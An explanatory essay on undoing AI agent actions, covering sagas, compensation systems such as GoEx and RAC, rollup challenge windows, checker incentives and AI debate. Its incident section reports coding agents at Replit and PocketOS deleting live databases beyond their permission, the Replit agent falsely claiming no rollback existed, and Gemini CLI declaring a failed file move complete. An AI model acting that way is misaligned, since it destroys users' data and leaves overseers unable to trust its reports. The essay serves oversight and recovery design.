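When a company splits a task into parts that run one after another, a part can fail after earlier ones have already taken effect. The company can't discard those effects, so it has to offset them one at a time.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to do this for databases. A database usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so one that lasts for hours keeps everybody else waiting. They proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each short transaction T commits and releases its locks at once, and has a compensating transaction C that offsets it. For a saga with n steps, the system guarantees one of two results:

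- Every step runs: T1, T2, …, Tn.
- The first j steps run, and then their compensations run in reverse: T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The last step needs no compensation, since the saga ends once that step succeeds. The disadvantage is that other people can see a half-finished saga and act on it.

### A saga that fails at the third step

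Suppose the agent arranges the training day in four steps, with these made-up prices.

| Step | Action | Compensation | Residue if cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the hotel room for $600 | Cancel the room | $50 fee |
| 2 | Order thirty lunches for $450 | Cancel the lunches | $40 fee |
| 3 | Book the trainer | Cancel the trainer | None, because the booking fails |
| 4 | Email the attendees | None | None, because the email never goes out |

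The trainer is busy that day, so the third step fails. The system cancels the lunches and then the room, and the company gets back $960 of its $1,050. The cancellations don't recover the other $90, which went to fees, or bring back any guest the hotel turned away in the meantime.

The email comes last because nobody can unsend it. In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recommend splitting a task with two irreversible steps into two workflows, so that each ends with one. Starting with the step most likely to fail also helps. If the agent had asked the trainer before booking anything else, it would have had no bookings to cancel when the trainer refused.

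Garcia-Molina and Salem also let the program retry a failed step or try an alternative, which is sometimes better than undoing everything. If another trainer is available for $60 more, hiring that trainer costs less than cancelling the lunches and the room.

### The case for checking afterwards

A programmer writes a saga's steps and compensations in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes. In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for letting a language model act and then having a person check the result, which they call post-facto validation. They argue that code is hard to understand, so people can often judge what it did more easily than what it is about to do. Their system, GoEx, limits the risk by undoing actions where possible and otherwise restricting what the agent can access.

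To undo a call to an outside service, GoEx looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has none, the language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. One such error is tolerable if it affects a Slack message, but not if it affects the only copy of a database.

For databases, GoEx offers two kinds of undo. It can keep the transaction open until the user has seen the result, which guarantees that the change can be rolled back but may make other users wait. Or it can commit the change and rely on a reverse operation written by the model. To test the reverse operation first, GoEx has the model write a small mock version of the database, runs the action and the undo there, and reports the outcome to the user. This test is useful, but because the same model writes the action, the undo and the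 mock database, one wrong assumption could affect all three.

Damage confinement, the paper's term for restricting what the agent can reach, is cruder. GoEx searches the user's request for the name of a service and unlocks only the credentials for that service, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to a bank account. But confinement wouldn't prevent the mistake in the paper's main example, in which an assistant that should email the user's boss instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The assistant needs access to the email account to do its job.

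Patil and colleagues argue by analogy that people judge results better than code, but they didn't test this. It is probably better to taste a cake than to check the recipe, though with an audit report it may be better to check the process. Their argument is most convincing when a mistake would be obvious in the result, as with a badly formatted table.

Relying on undoing actions works less well when a bad result looks like a good one. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent thought it had worked. It then tried to move each file into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. Finally, it listed the old folder, found it empty, as it would be after a successful move, and declared that stage complete. Anyone who had noticed the first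 command fail could have prevented the loss.

Even where results are easier to judge, the person may be able to judge them before they take effect. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer dry runs, which would show the effects of a call without making any changes. Cordon's private workspace already does this for files. The argument for judging results therefore mainly supports running the work early. It supports committing early only when nobody can preview the result, as with a hotel's reply to a booking request.

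### Automatic compensation for agents

GoEx leaves it to the user to ask for an undo. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a system from the software company WSO2 that starts the recovery itself. RAC logs every tool call an agent makes. When a call fails, it takes these steps:

1. It retries the call if the problem seems temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for another tool that could do the job.
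3. If that fails too, it compensates for every completed call in the log, latest first.
4. It tells the agent what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

Atomix also runs compensating actions in reverse order when a task aborts. Unlike Atomix, RAC doesn't hold back irreversible calls. RAC finds each compensating action in the developer's settings or the tool's description, and if neither lists one, it uses a model to identify one.

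On simulated airline tasks, agents succeeded 97% of the time with RAC and 82% without it. On telecom tasks, the figures were 99% and 45%. However, SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans a whole task and its compensations in advance, did about as well as RAC on both.

One of the harder tests closely resembles the training-day example. The agent has to book flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, leaving no unwanted bookings, while SagaLLM succeeded in one and an ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three runs, a drop that Perera and colleagues blame on hallucinations. Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, but they show that a log doesn't guarantee a clean undo. In this test, RAC relied on a model to choose the compensations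 and fill in their details, so compensations written by a developer might have worked better.

RAC also recorded 15 compensations on this task with Gemini, although two cancellations would have been enough. The agent probably kept rebooking after each rollback. With real airlines, each attempt could add more fees. On an impossible task with the usual limits removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might behave differently. Either way, a company should limit how many times an agent can repeat and undo the same step.

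If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this by pointing out that printing text has no opposite, and that stopping at every such call would interfere with ordinary work. But sending an email has no opposite either, and it does have side effects. It is safer to treat any tool without a compensation as irreversible, unless it is labeled as changing nothing.

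RAC also needs an error to trigger it, so, like Atomix, it won't detect a hotel booked for the wrong date if every call succeeds. WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* acknowledges this limit and says that agents shouldn't take irreversible actions with serious effects unless a person approves them. Deferred verification is therefore still necessary, and automatic compensation only speeds up the response once a person or system has found the error.

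### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to his posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent confirmed the deletion when he questioned it, but said that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He announced both the deletion and the recovery on 18 July, a day after the agent wiped the database, so restoring it took about a day at most.

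Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. According to Replit's public documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025), a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed the agent's false answer.

The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it about thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that a password or key didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential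 to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. One call, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were, so Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

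Railway had recovered all the data by 1 May, a week after the deletion, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to that interface.

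PocketOS lost no data permanently, but it still suffered considerable harm. Restoring the database could not undo the disruption to its customers on Saturday morning. The old backup also left customers who had signed up in the previous three months paying for accounts that no longer existed.

In both cases, a person found the deletion quickly because a missing database is hard to overlook. If the agent had changed a few rental dates instead, people might not have noticed until a customer arrived on the wrong day. These two cases became public because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often agents delete data or how often recovery works. In one less prominent report, a support post titled *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo writes that Railway's built-in agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error.

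Vanlightly concludes that an agent that has lost track of the situation shouldn't carry out its own repair, since the misunderstanding that caused the damage can also spoil the recovery. The agents at Replit and Google were both wrong about what had happened to the data. A person or a separate program should therefore decide what can be restored, using the system's records rather than the agent's account of them.

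### Testing an undo before relying on it

A backup is useful only if it can be restored. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer, mycal2, had backups, but the restored volume never connected to the database. Railway eventually recovered the data another way and admitted that the normal restore "was never going to work". A trial restore would have revealed the problem before the customer needed the data.

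At Cleveland Clinic, fifty staff practise restoring data four times a year, and about 500 take part in a yearly test of every application. A small company can do much less, but it should at least restore last week's files to a spare folder and cancel a test booking. The rehearsal should also include a crash halfway through the undo. Stonebraker and colleagues write that many developers can write and test a saga, but few get it right when the server crashes. The system must record each step and each compensation in storage that survives a crash, so that it can continue from where it stopped.

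The agent must also be unable to delete the means of recovery. PocketOS's ordinary backups didn't meet this requirement because one credential could delete both the database and the backups. The simplest check is to take every credential the agent could find, including any in forgotten files, and try to delete a test backup with each one. If any attempt succeeds, the backup offers little protection from the agent. GoEx's method of unlocking only the services named in a request wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent found its credential on the machine. Railway's 48-hour delay helps, provided the same credential can't cancel it and somebody notices the deletion in time.

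Undoing an action twice shouldn't cause new harm. Suppose the agent cancels the lunches and the caterer's system refunds $410, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it could receive a second refund of money that belongs to somebody else. Garcia-Molina and Salem's example of a compensation, subtracting one from the number of reserved seats on a flight, has the same weakness. If it runs twice, the count will be one too low, and the airline may sell a seat that somebody has already reserved.

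The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the system repeats a request, so that the service can recognise and ignore the repeat. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines such keys with a check before every retry. After an unclear reply, the software checks whether the action has taken effect. It retries only if it hasn't, and if the software can't tell, it waits and checks again. In simulated tasks, this reduced duplicate actions without much changing how often the agent succeeded.

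Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key partly from the time of the request, rounded to a set interval. For an undo, it seems safer to use the log number of the original action instead, because a system that crashes and recalculates a time-based key an hour later might get a different one. The caterer would then treat the repeated cancellation as a separate request.

If the service doesn't support keys, Stonebraker and colleagues suggest comparing its records before and after the request. If nothing has changed, the system can send the request again. If the records show the expected result, the work is done. If they show anything else, a person may have to find out what happened.

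An undo should also preserve other people's later work. Replit's rollback saved Lemkin's database, but Replit warns in its documentation that a rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. Waiting longer to restore therefore means losing more good work. Waghmare and Sufi's three-way merge avoids this loss for text files, but other kinds of data need their own merge rules.

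Stonebraker and colleagues give the example of an employee who receives a 10% raise and then a separate $5 raise. If the employee originally earned $1,000 a week, the new pay is $1,105, and undoing only the first raise should leave $1,005. The system can do this by subtracting the $100 that the first raise added, as long as it recorded that amount. Restoring the original $1,000 would erase the second raise, and dividing $1,105 by 1.1 would give about $1,004.55. If the agent gave the raise to a whole department, the log must also list who received it, or the undo could cut the pay of somebody who joined later.

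Even a careful compensation can't reverse every decision people made in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* aims to preserve the work of later transactions and leave the database consistent, but it allows the final state to differ from what it would have been without the original action.

Finally, the company needs to know if an undo has only partly worked. RAC's published procedure stops the rollback and reports an error as soon as one compensation fails. If the caterer's cancellation page is down, RAC won't go on to cancel the hotel room, and the company may miss the deadline for a refund. It would be better to continue with any compensations that don't depend on the failed one, then report which succeeded and which are still outstanding.

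A service can report success after making only some of the changes, so Mansoor and colleagues check every part of the intended result. For an invoice, their software checks that a row exists and that it has the right invoice number and amount. For the training day, the company should confirm that the hotel and the caterer have both cancelled their bookings and that the refunds add up to $960.

When a compensation keeps failing, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest giving the program a second way to carry it out, or asking a person to fix the problem. They admit that relying on a person isn't elegant, but a saga holds no locks while it waits, so other work can continue. If the failed compensation is a hotel cancellation, though, the system has to alert someone who can phone the hotel before the cancellation deadline.

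## Setting how long a result stays open to challenge

A hotel's cancellation deadline limits how long the company has to notice a wrong booking, decide what to do and cancel. Optimistic rollups have a similar deadline, and their designers have publicly debated its length for years. Arbitrum's dispute procedure, BoLD, which has been live since February 2025, shows what has to happen before the deadline.

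### How a dispute runs on Arbitrum

Suppose two bookkeepers add up the same 1,024 invoices and reach different totals. A referee can find a mistake without redoing the whole sum by asking both for their running total after invoice 512. If those totals match, the referee searches the second half next, and otherwise the first. After ten such questions, one invoice is left, and the bookkeepers agree on the total before it but not after it. The referee adds that invoice to see who got it wrong.

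BoLD does the same with the steps of a computation. A dispute over 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 halvings.

| Halvings so far | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 |

Doubling the length of the computation adds only one halving. Arbitrum's *BoLD* describes the full procedure:

1. About once an hour, a validator posts a claim about the rollup's latest state and backs it with a bond of 3,600 ether, roughly $9 million at October 2024 prices.
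2. Anyone who computes a different result can post a rival claim with a bond of their own.
3. The two sides halve the disputed stretch, which can contain up to 2^26 blocks of transactions, until they reach the first block they disagree about.
4. They halve the work inside that block, first into one of 2^19 large chunks and then into one of the 2^23 steps in that chunk. Each of these stages requires a further, smaller bond.
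5. Ethereum runs the one remaining step itself and rejects the side that got it wrong.

This takes at most 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings. Each claim has a clock that runs only while no rival is contesting it, and the claim becomes final when the clock reaches the full challenge period, so the final step doesn't confirm the winning claim at once. The loser forfeits its bonds.

The idea is older than rollups. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considered a client with a weak computer who hands a calculation to several cloud servers. The client is sure to get the right answer if at least one server is honest. A later version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), included a working prototype for Windows programs.

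In the original method, each server had to defend its own answer. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) explain in *Dave* how an attacker could abuse this by posting the correct answer and then losing on purpose by lying about the intermediate steps. BoLD and a rival procedure, Dave, prevent this by making each side commit at the start to a fingerprint of the whole sequence of intermediate states. Nobody can change those states afterwards, so anyone can defend a claim, and a stranger can take over if an honest party goes offline halfway through.

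### Why the window lasts for days

Finding an error and working through the dispute don't take very long. Every Arbitrum node recomputes the results by default and warns its operator about any claim that doesn't match its own results. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, the heaviest computing in a dispute took two and a half hours on a rented server and cost about $2.50. Most of the challenge window is there in case someone blocks the honest side from responding.

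Every move in a dispute is an Ethereum transaction. A group that controlled most of Ethereum's validators, the computers that agree on each new block, could leave those transactions out until the honest side ran out of time. It couldn't steal money from an ordinary Ethereum account this way, but it could get a false claim confirmed and empty a rollup. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by a group that rates rollups, divides the usual seven days as follows:

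- One day for people to detect the censorship.
- Five days to agree on, write and activate a change to Ethereum that removes the censors.
- One day for the honest side to play the dispute.

Even the first day is for detecting the censorship, since the nodes will have spotted the false claim well before that. The next five days, for responding to the censorship, are a guess with one good precedent. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin says its fastest emergency change, in 2016, took six days. L2BEAT says that, as far as it knows, nobody has discussed such a response in detail. One reader replied that a more contentious change the same year took almost a month.

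The window's length depends on the total delay an attacker can cause, although people often attribute it to the number of moves in a dispute. Each side's time is counted across all its moves, much as on a chess clock. In a dispute of about 70 moves, the honest side makes about 35. An attacker who delays each of those by five hours uses up 175 hours of the honest side's time, a little over seven days. Delaying a single move for a week would do about as much damage.

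The challenge window on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum rollup, is about 6.4 days because of a mistake. Its developers counted the window in Ethereum blocks and assumed one block every 13 seconds, but Ethereum now produces one every 12. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* describes the mistake and announces a cut in the minimum window from seven days to five for Stage 1 rollups, in which a security council can still overrule the code. The minimum stays at seven days for Stage 2 rollups, where the code is in control.

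L2BEAT reasoned that if a council can already take over a Stage 1 rollup, there is little point in protecting it against a takeover of Ethereum. The remaining threats are bribery and network failures. A briber pays block builders to leave out the defender's transaction, and has to outbid the defender in every block until the challenge window closes. If the briber has $10 billion, the average bribe per block can be at most $10 billion divided by the number of blocks in the window. L2BEAT's *Cont* calculates how much a defender needs to outbid that.

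| Window | Blocks | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $33 million |
| 24 hours | 7,200 | $1.39 million |
| 7 days | 50,400 | about $200,000 |

The calculation assumes that the defender needs to get only one transaction through, and that this transaction extends the window to seven days. If the defender has to get all 60 of its possible moves through within a week, the figure is at least $12 million, according to Arbitrum's *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*. L2BEAT allowed one day for bribery and four days for network failures, which is eight times as long as the worst failure in Ethereum's history. Base, another optimistic rollup, cut its own window to five days in June 2026.

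### The case for one or two days

Users rarely wait for the window to close. Instead they use a fast bridge, a business that pays them immediately from its own money for a fee, then makes the slow withdrawal itself. The bridge takes on the wait and the risk that the withdrawal is late or fails, but the rollup's result is no more final than before.

That can get expensive when everyone is leaving at once. In a reply to Buterin, a developer of the bridge Across estimated that getting someone to lock up $10 million costs 2% or more for seven days, perhaps 0.25% for one day and 0.02% for an hour. On a $10,000 withdrawal, that would be $200 or more, $25 and $2. Ordinary fees are much lower, and a developer at another bridge expected a one-day window to reduce them by only 20–30%, because locking up money for a day would still be relatively expensive and margins are already low.

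*I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows* bases Buterin's case for shorter windows on what could plausibly go wrong short of a takeover. Ethereum's longest failure lasted 12 hours. If another that long began just as the only person able to object woke from eight hours' sleep, 20 hours would be lost, which is still less than a day. Buterin concedes that one day is too short for a newcomer to set up a node and trust the software enough to stake 3,600 ether on it, or for a security council to deal with a bug. He would therefore let any one member of the council extend the window to seven days or longer.

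Some replies were hostile. One respondent warned that teams with a comfortable short window would never bother to bring their rollups to Stage 2, and another that a successful theft could permanently damage Ethereum's reputation. A third questioned whether seven days protects anybody, since the community might not reorganise Ethereum to save a small rollup. The most useful suggestion was to let users withdraw about 1% of a rollup's funds after one day and the rest after seven.

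The extension switch seems the best idea in the debate, because it separates the time needed to object from the time needed to settle the objection. Only the time to object has to fit into the normal window. But the switch works only if an objection can pause the countdown and people can't abuse the switch.

### Disputes meant only to cause delay

An attacker who can't get a false claim accepted may still be able to delay everyone else. Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, calls this a delay attack in *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*. In the version of Arbitrum that ran from 2020, an attacker willing to lose N stakes could cause a delay of about N challenge periods. One accomplice backed a false claim, and the others backed the true one but deliberately lost to the first, one at a time and as slowly as the rules allowed, before an honest party got its turn.

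BoLD resolves disputes between all competing claims at the same time, so extra false claims don't add delay. In the worst case, a challenge comes in the last minute of the window, which can add a second full period. On Arbitrum One, the two periods total 12.8 days, plus a two-day grace period in which the security council can intervene.

The delay affects every pending withdrawal, including those nobody disputes. Arbitrum used the cost of this delay to set the size of the bond. If people wanted to withdraw all $3.4 billion on the rollup and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week would cost them about $3.27 million, so the bond should be larger than that.

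A large bond also keeps honest people out, and Dave was designed to solve this problem. Nehab and colleagues object that an attacker with about 6.5 times the defenders' money could defeat BoLD and take everything on the rollup. Dave requires bonds of only 3 ether, so more people can afford to challenge errors, and a rich attacker can do little more than slow it down. But small bonds also make it cheap to cause delays. Shoup calculates in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that a single false claim would delay Dave by 1.75 days and eight would delay it by about five days, even without censorship.

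### The same condition for an AI agent

An agent's action can safely run before its check only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to undo < time until the undo expires or somebody relies on the result, whichever comes first

On the left, the company should use the longest times it expects, because an average would understate the delay over a weekend when nobody is in the office.

Suppose the agent books the hotel room at 9 a.m. on Monday, and cancellation is free until noon on Friday, 99 hours later. A colleague compares new bookings with the schedule once a day, so an error could go unnoticed for 24 hours. The manager may take another 24 hours to decide, and cancelling takes an hour. The total is 49 hours, well within the 99 available, so the agent can book the room before anyone checks the booking.

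But if the agent sends the invitations on Tuesday morning, people will start buying train tickets 24 hours after the booking, and the booking will no longer meet the condition. The company can fix this without a faster manager by holding the invitations until 10 a.m. on Wednesday, when the 49 hours are over. The hotel's deadline is then the only one that matters.

Optimistic execution doesn't work for a payment to a caterer if the review happens after the bank has sent the money. Suppose the agent makes the payment at 2 p.m., the bank sends transfers out at 3 p.m. and the finance team reviews the day's payments at 5 p.m. The money will have been gone for two hours before anyone checks. A review at 2:30 p.m. would catch this payment but miss one made at 2:50. The company could have the agent schedule payments for the next day to give the finance team time to review them, but that would be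 an upfront check because it would happen before the money is sent.

On a rollup, an objection stops the withdrawal because the rollup still holds the money. An objection doesn't pause the hotel's deadline, so the window must also leave time for the manager to decide and for the action to be undone. Where the company controls the next step, such as sending the invitations or making a scheduled payment, it can copy Buterin's switch by letting any employee freeze that step while someone more senior decides.

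A freeze needs some protection against delay attacks. A company can't reasonably ask its staff to post a bond, but it can review all the objections to an action together, as BoLD does, so that ten objections take no longer than one. It can also refuse to restart the clock when somebody repeats an objection. These protections matter more if software can trigger a freeze, because an outsider could then halt the agent's work by sending it suspicious-looking emails.

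The response was also the slow part at PocketOS. Crane reported the deleted database within minutes, but Railway had no window for reversing the deletion. Railway has since added a 48-hour window, which would have been more than enough.

Less obvious errors may take the longest to detect. A rollup node finds a false claim by repeating the calculation, but repeating an agent's work won't reveal that a date is wrong if the agent copied it correctly from an outdated schedule.

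The people affected by an action could help catch errors if they knew about it and had a way to object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. They found clear descriptions of where checkpoints were placed in six, of how to recover from a wrong action in two, and of how anyone could contest one in just one. The systems may have controls that the documents don't mention, but a company choosing an agent product will often have to ask the vendor for the numbers it needs or measure them itself.

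A company can also pay out immediately and carry the risk itself during the wait, as fast bridges do. Suppose a shop's agent approves a $40 refund for a parcel that the courier lost, and the courier takes two weeks to decide on the claim. The shop can refund the customer now and accept the risk that the courier refuses. This works because the shop can afford to lose $40 and the harm is only money. It wouldn't work for an action that might leak a salary list, because nobody can take on that risk for the people listed.

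### What a fraud proof of an AI action would be

Settling a dispute can take anywhere from a second to several weeks, depending on who or what decides it. Ethereum can settle a rollup dispute because both sides agree on the starting state and the rules, and the last step has exactly one right result. Researchers have set up something similar for one question about AI, whether a provider ran the model it was paid to run.

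*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Two providers who disagree narrow their dispute to one training step and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee repeats. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two honest providers can get slightly different results. Verde makes all chips use the same order, which slows a small language model by about 60%.

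*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts small differences instead. At the last operation, the challenger can choose either a mechanical check against the largest rounding error theoretically possible or a committee vote using tighter limits measured on real chips. Attempts to change a language model's next word while staying within the limit succeeded up to 2.4% of the time with the mechanical check alone. None succeeded under the tighter limits. But the tighter limits rely on a committee with an honest majority, so a vote can decide even this fairly mechanical question.

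Neither system would flag the salary email, because a perfect record of the computation would prove only that the provider ran the model the company paid for.

The claim "this email was harmful" has no agreed starting state or rules. Cutting the email in half doesn't help, because a sentence and an attachment that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Sometimes the dispute can be narrowed to something a program can check. If the complaint is that the email gives the wrong date, a program can compare that date with the one in the hotel's confirmation.

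AI debate is an attempt to do this for much harder questions. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a weaker judge decides. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version in which one side makes a series of claims, and the other either accepts each claim or stops the debate to dispute it. The judge then rules only on the disputed claim, much as Ethereum runs only the disputed step.

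This depends on somebody being able to find the bad step. In a rollup dispute, both sides have a complete record of the computation, so repeated halving always leads to the place where the records diverge. An argument can have a flaw hidden among thousands of plausible steps, and an honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes how this problem of obfuscated arguments made earlier protocols fail when the debaters had equal but limited computing power. A newer protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), handles more kinds of question but requires a stable conclusion, roughly one that small errors in the supporting claims don't overturn. A decision about an email may not be stable in this sense, because it can depend on one small fact, such as whether a recipient already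 knew the salaries.

An optimistic system that has no program to settle disputes can leave them to people. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, has used an optimistic oracle called UMA to report results. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* explains that somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless another person disputes it in time. If someone disputes it, the holders of UMA's token vote.

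In one market, people traded $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. The bonds and the waiting period couldn't settle what counts as a suit. UMA's tokens were worth $95 million in total. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, which raised fears that a few people could choose the result they had bet on.

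Competing markets have dealt with this by deciding earlier how bets will be judged. According to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, Hyperliquid settles each bet from a data source named in advance, and Kalshi decides disputes under rules it has filed with a regulator. A company can do the same with an agent's task by writing down, before the agent starts, what would show that the work was wrong.

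### Tasks that have a referee

Some AI work comes with a suitable referee, at least for part of what could go wrong.

| Complaint | What can settle it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code fails an agreed test | Running the test again | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| The code passes text where a number belongs | A type checker, which finds such mismatches without running the code | Whether the code does the right thing |
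| The refund was over the £100 limit | The written policy and the payment record | Whether the customer deserved a refund |
| The email gives the wrong date | The hotel's confirmation | Whether the hotel has the right date |
| The email was harmful | A person's judgement | |

For the first four, anybody can submit a fraud proof, such as a failing test or a payment record showing £120. As on a rollup, one valid counterexample is enough to reject the work. Deciding the challenge takes seconds or minutes, which leaves more of the window for finding the error.

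A referee of this kind needs the same starting point as the agent. If a test passes on one computer and fails on another, or the hotel has changed its web page since the booking, both sides can be honest and still disagree. The company should save the files, software versions and outside pages the agent relied on. It should also keep the tests and the policy where the agent can't edit them, because an agent that can change the test can remove the evidence against it.

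For the last row, the company has to choose a person to decide, and settle in advance what happens if that person doesn't answer in time. Accepting the result by default, as a rollup does when nobody challenges it, is a poor choice while an objection is still undecided, particularly when the action is cheap to undo. If a colleague thinks the hotel is unsuitable and the manager can't be reached by eleven on Friday, the company can cancel for free and book again on Monday, provided the hotel still has a room.

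## Making sure that someone checks

A rollup's challenge window is useless unless somebody recomputes the results while it is open. Blockchain researchers call the difficulty of arranging this the verifier's dilemma. If checkers are paid only for catching errors, and errors become rare, checking soon costs them more than they earn.

People have less reason to keep checking as the system gets better at deterring cheating. Suppose a check costs $1 and catching a false result pays $1,000. If one result in 500 is false, a checker spends $500 on average to earn each $1,000. The checker breaks even if one in 1,000 is false, and loses money if fewer are.

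### Why honesty on both sides doesn't last

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analysed this as a game between someone who posts results and someone who can check them. If the checker examines everything, the poster has no reason to cheat, so the checker spends $1 per check for nothing and does better by stopping. Once the checker stops, the poster can steal whatever the rollup holds, and checking becomes worthwhile again. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would gain by changing.

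The only stable outcome is one in which both sides act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching:

- Share of results that are false = C / (R + L)
- Share of results that the checker examines = U / (R + U)

Here C is the cost of a check, R is the deposit that a caught cheat loses to the checker, L is what the checker loses if a false result gets through, and U is what the cheat gains if it does. The $1,000 example has C = 1, R = 1,000 and L = 0. For a large rollup, Mamageishvili and Felten suggest C = $1, R = $1 million, L = $100,000 and U = $1 billion. With those values, about one result in 1.1 million is false, the checker examines 99.9% of all results, and about one result in 1.1 billion is false and gets through.

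A bigger deposit makes the checker look less often, because it also discourages cheating and so leaves fewer false results to find. Adding checkers doesn't help either. When twelve share the reward, each examines only about 44% of results, and false results become nearly six times as common as with one checker. The chance that all twelve skip a given result stays at about 1 in 1,000. Mamageishvili and Felten still see a reason to have more than one, since a lone checker may go offline.

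*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that no payment rule can make it stable for workers and checkers to always be honest if checkers report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs anything. When all the work is honest, a checker who reports "success" without looking is always right and earns the same as one who checks carefully.

Real rollups are probably safer than these models suggest, because some people check out of public spirit or to protect their reputation. But checking is still an unattractive job. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that Arbitrum's validators work continuously but typically earn nothing while every claim is correct. They must also pay for the computing and be ready to post the 3,600-ether bond.

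### Paying the people who object

A rollup can pay challengers out of the cheat's deposit, but Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, found that this often fails when only the first challenger gets paid. Their calculation uses five quantities:

- D, the deposit of the person who posted the false result
- α, the share of the deposit that goes to challengers, with the rest destroyed
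- N, the number of challengers
- c_init, the cost of finding the error, which every challenger pays
- c_proc, the cost of carrying the dispute through, which only the winner pays

Suppose the rollup picks the winner fairly, at random among those who object at about the same time. Each challenger then has a 1 in N chance of receiving αD − c_proc. To break even on average, that has to cover the cost of finding the error, which gives the condition:

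αD ≥ N·c_init + c_proc

If half of a $10,000 deposit is paid out, the reward is $5,000. When finding an error costs $100 and disputing it costs $500, that reward supports up to 45 challengers. If a 46th joins, all of them lose money on average.

The rollup can't pay out the whole deposit as a reward, because some challengers may be working with the cheat. If 40% of them are accomplices, the cheat's side recovers 40% of the reward on average. For that side to lose at least 80% of the deposit, the share paid out, α, can be at most 0.2 / 0.4, or one half.

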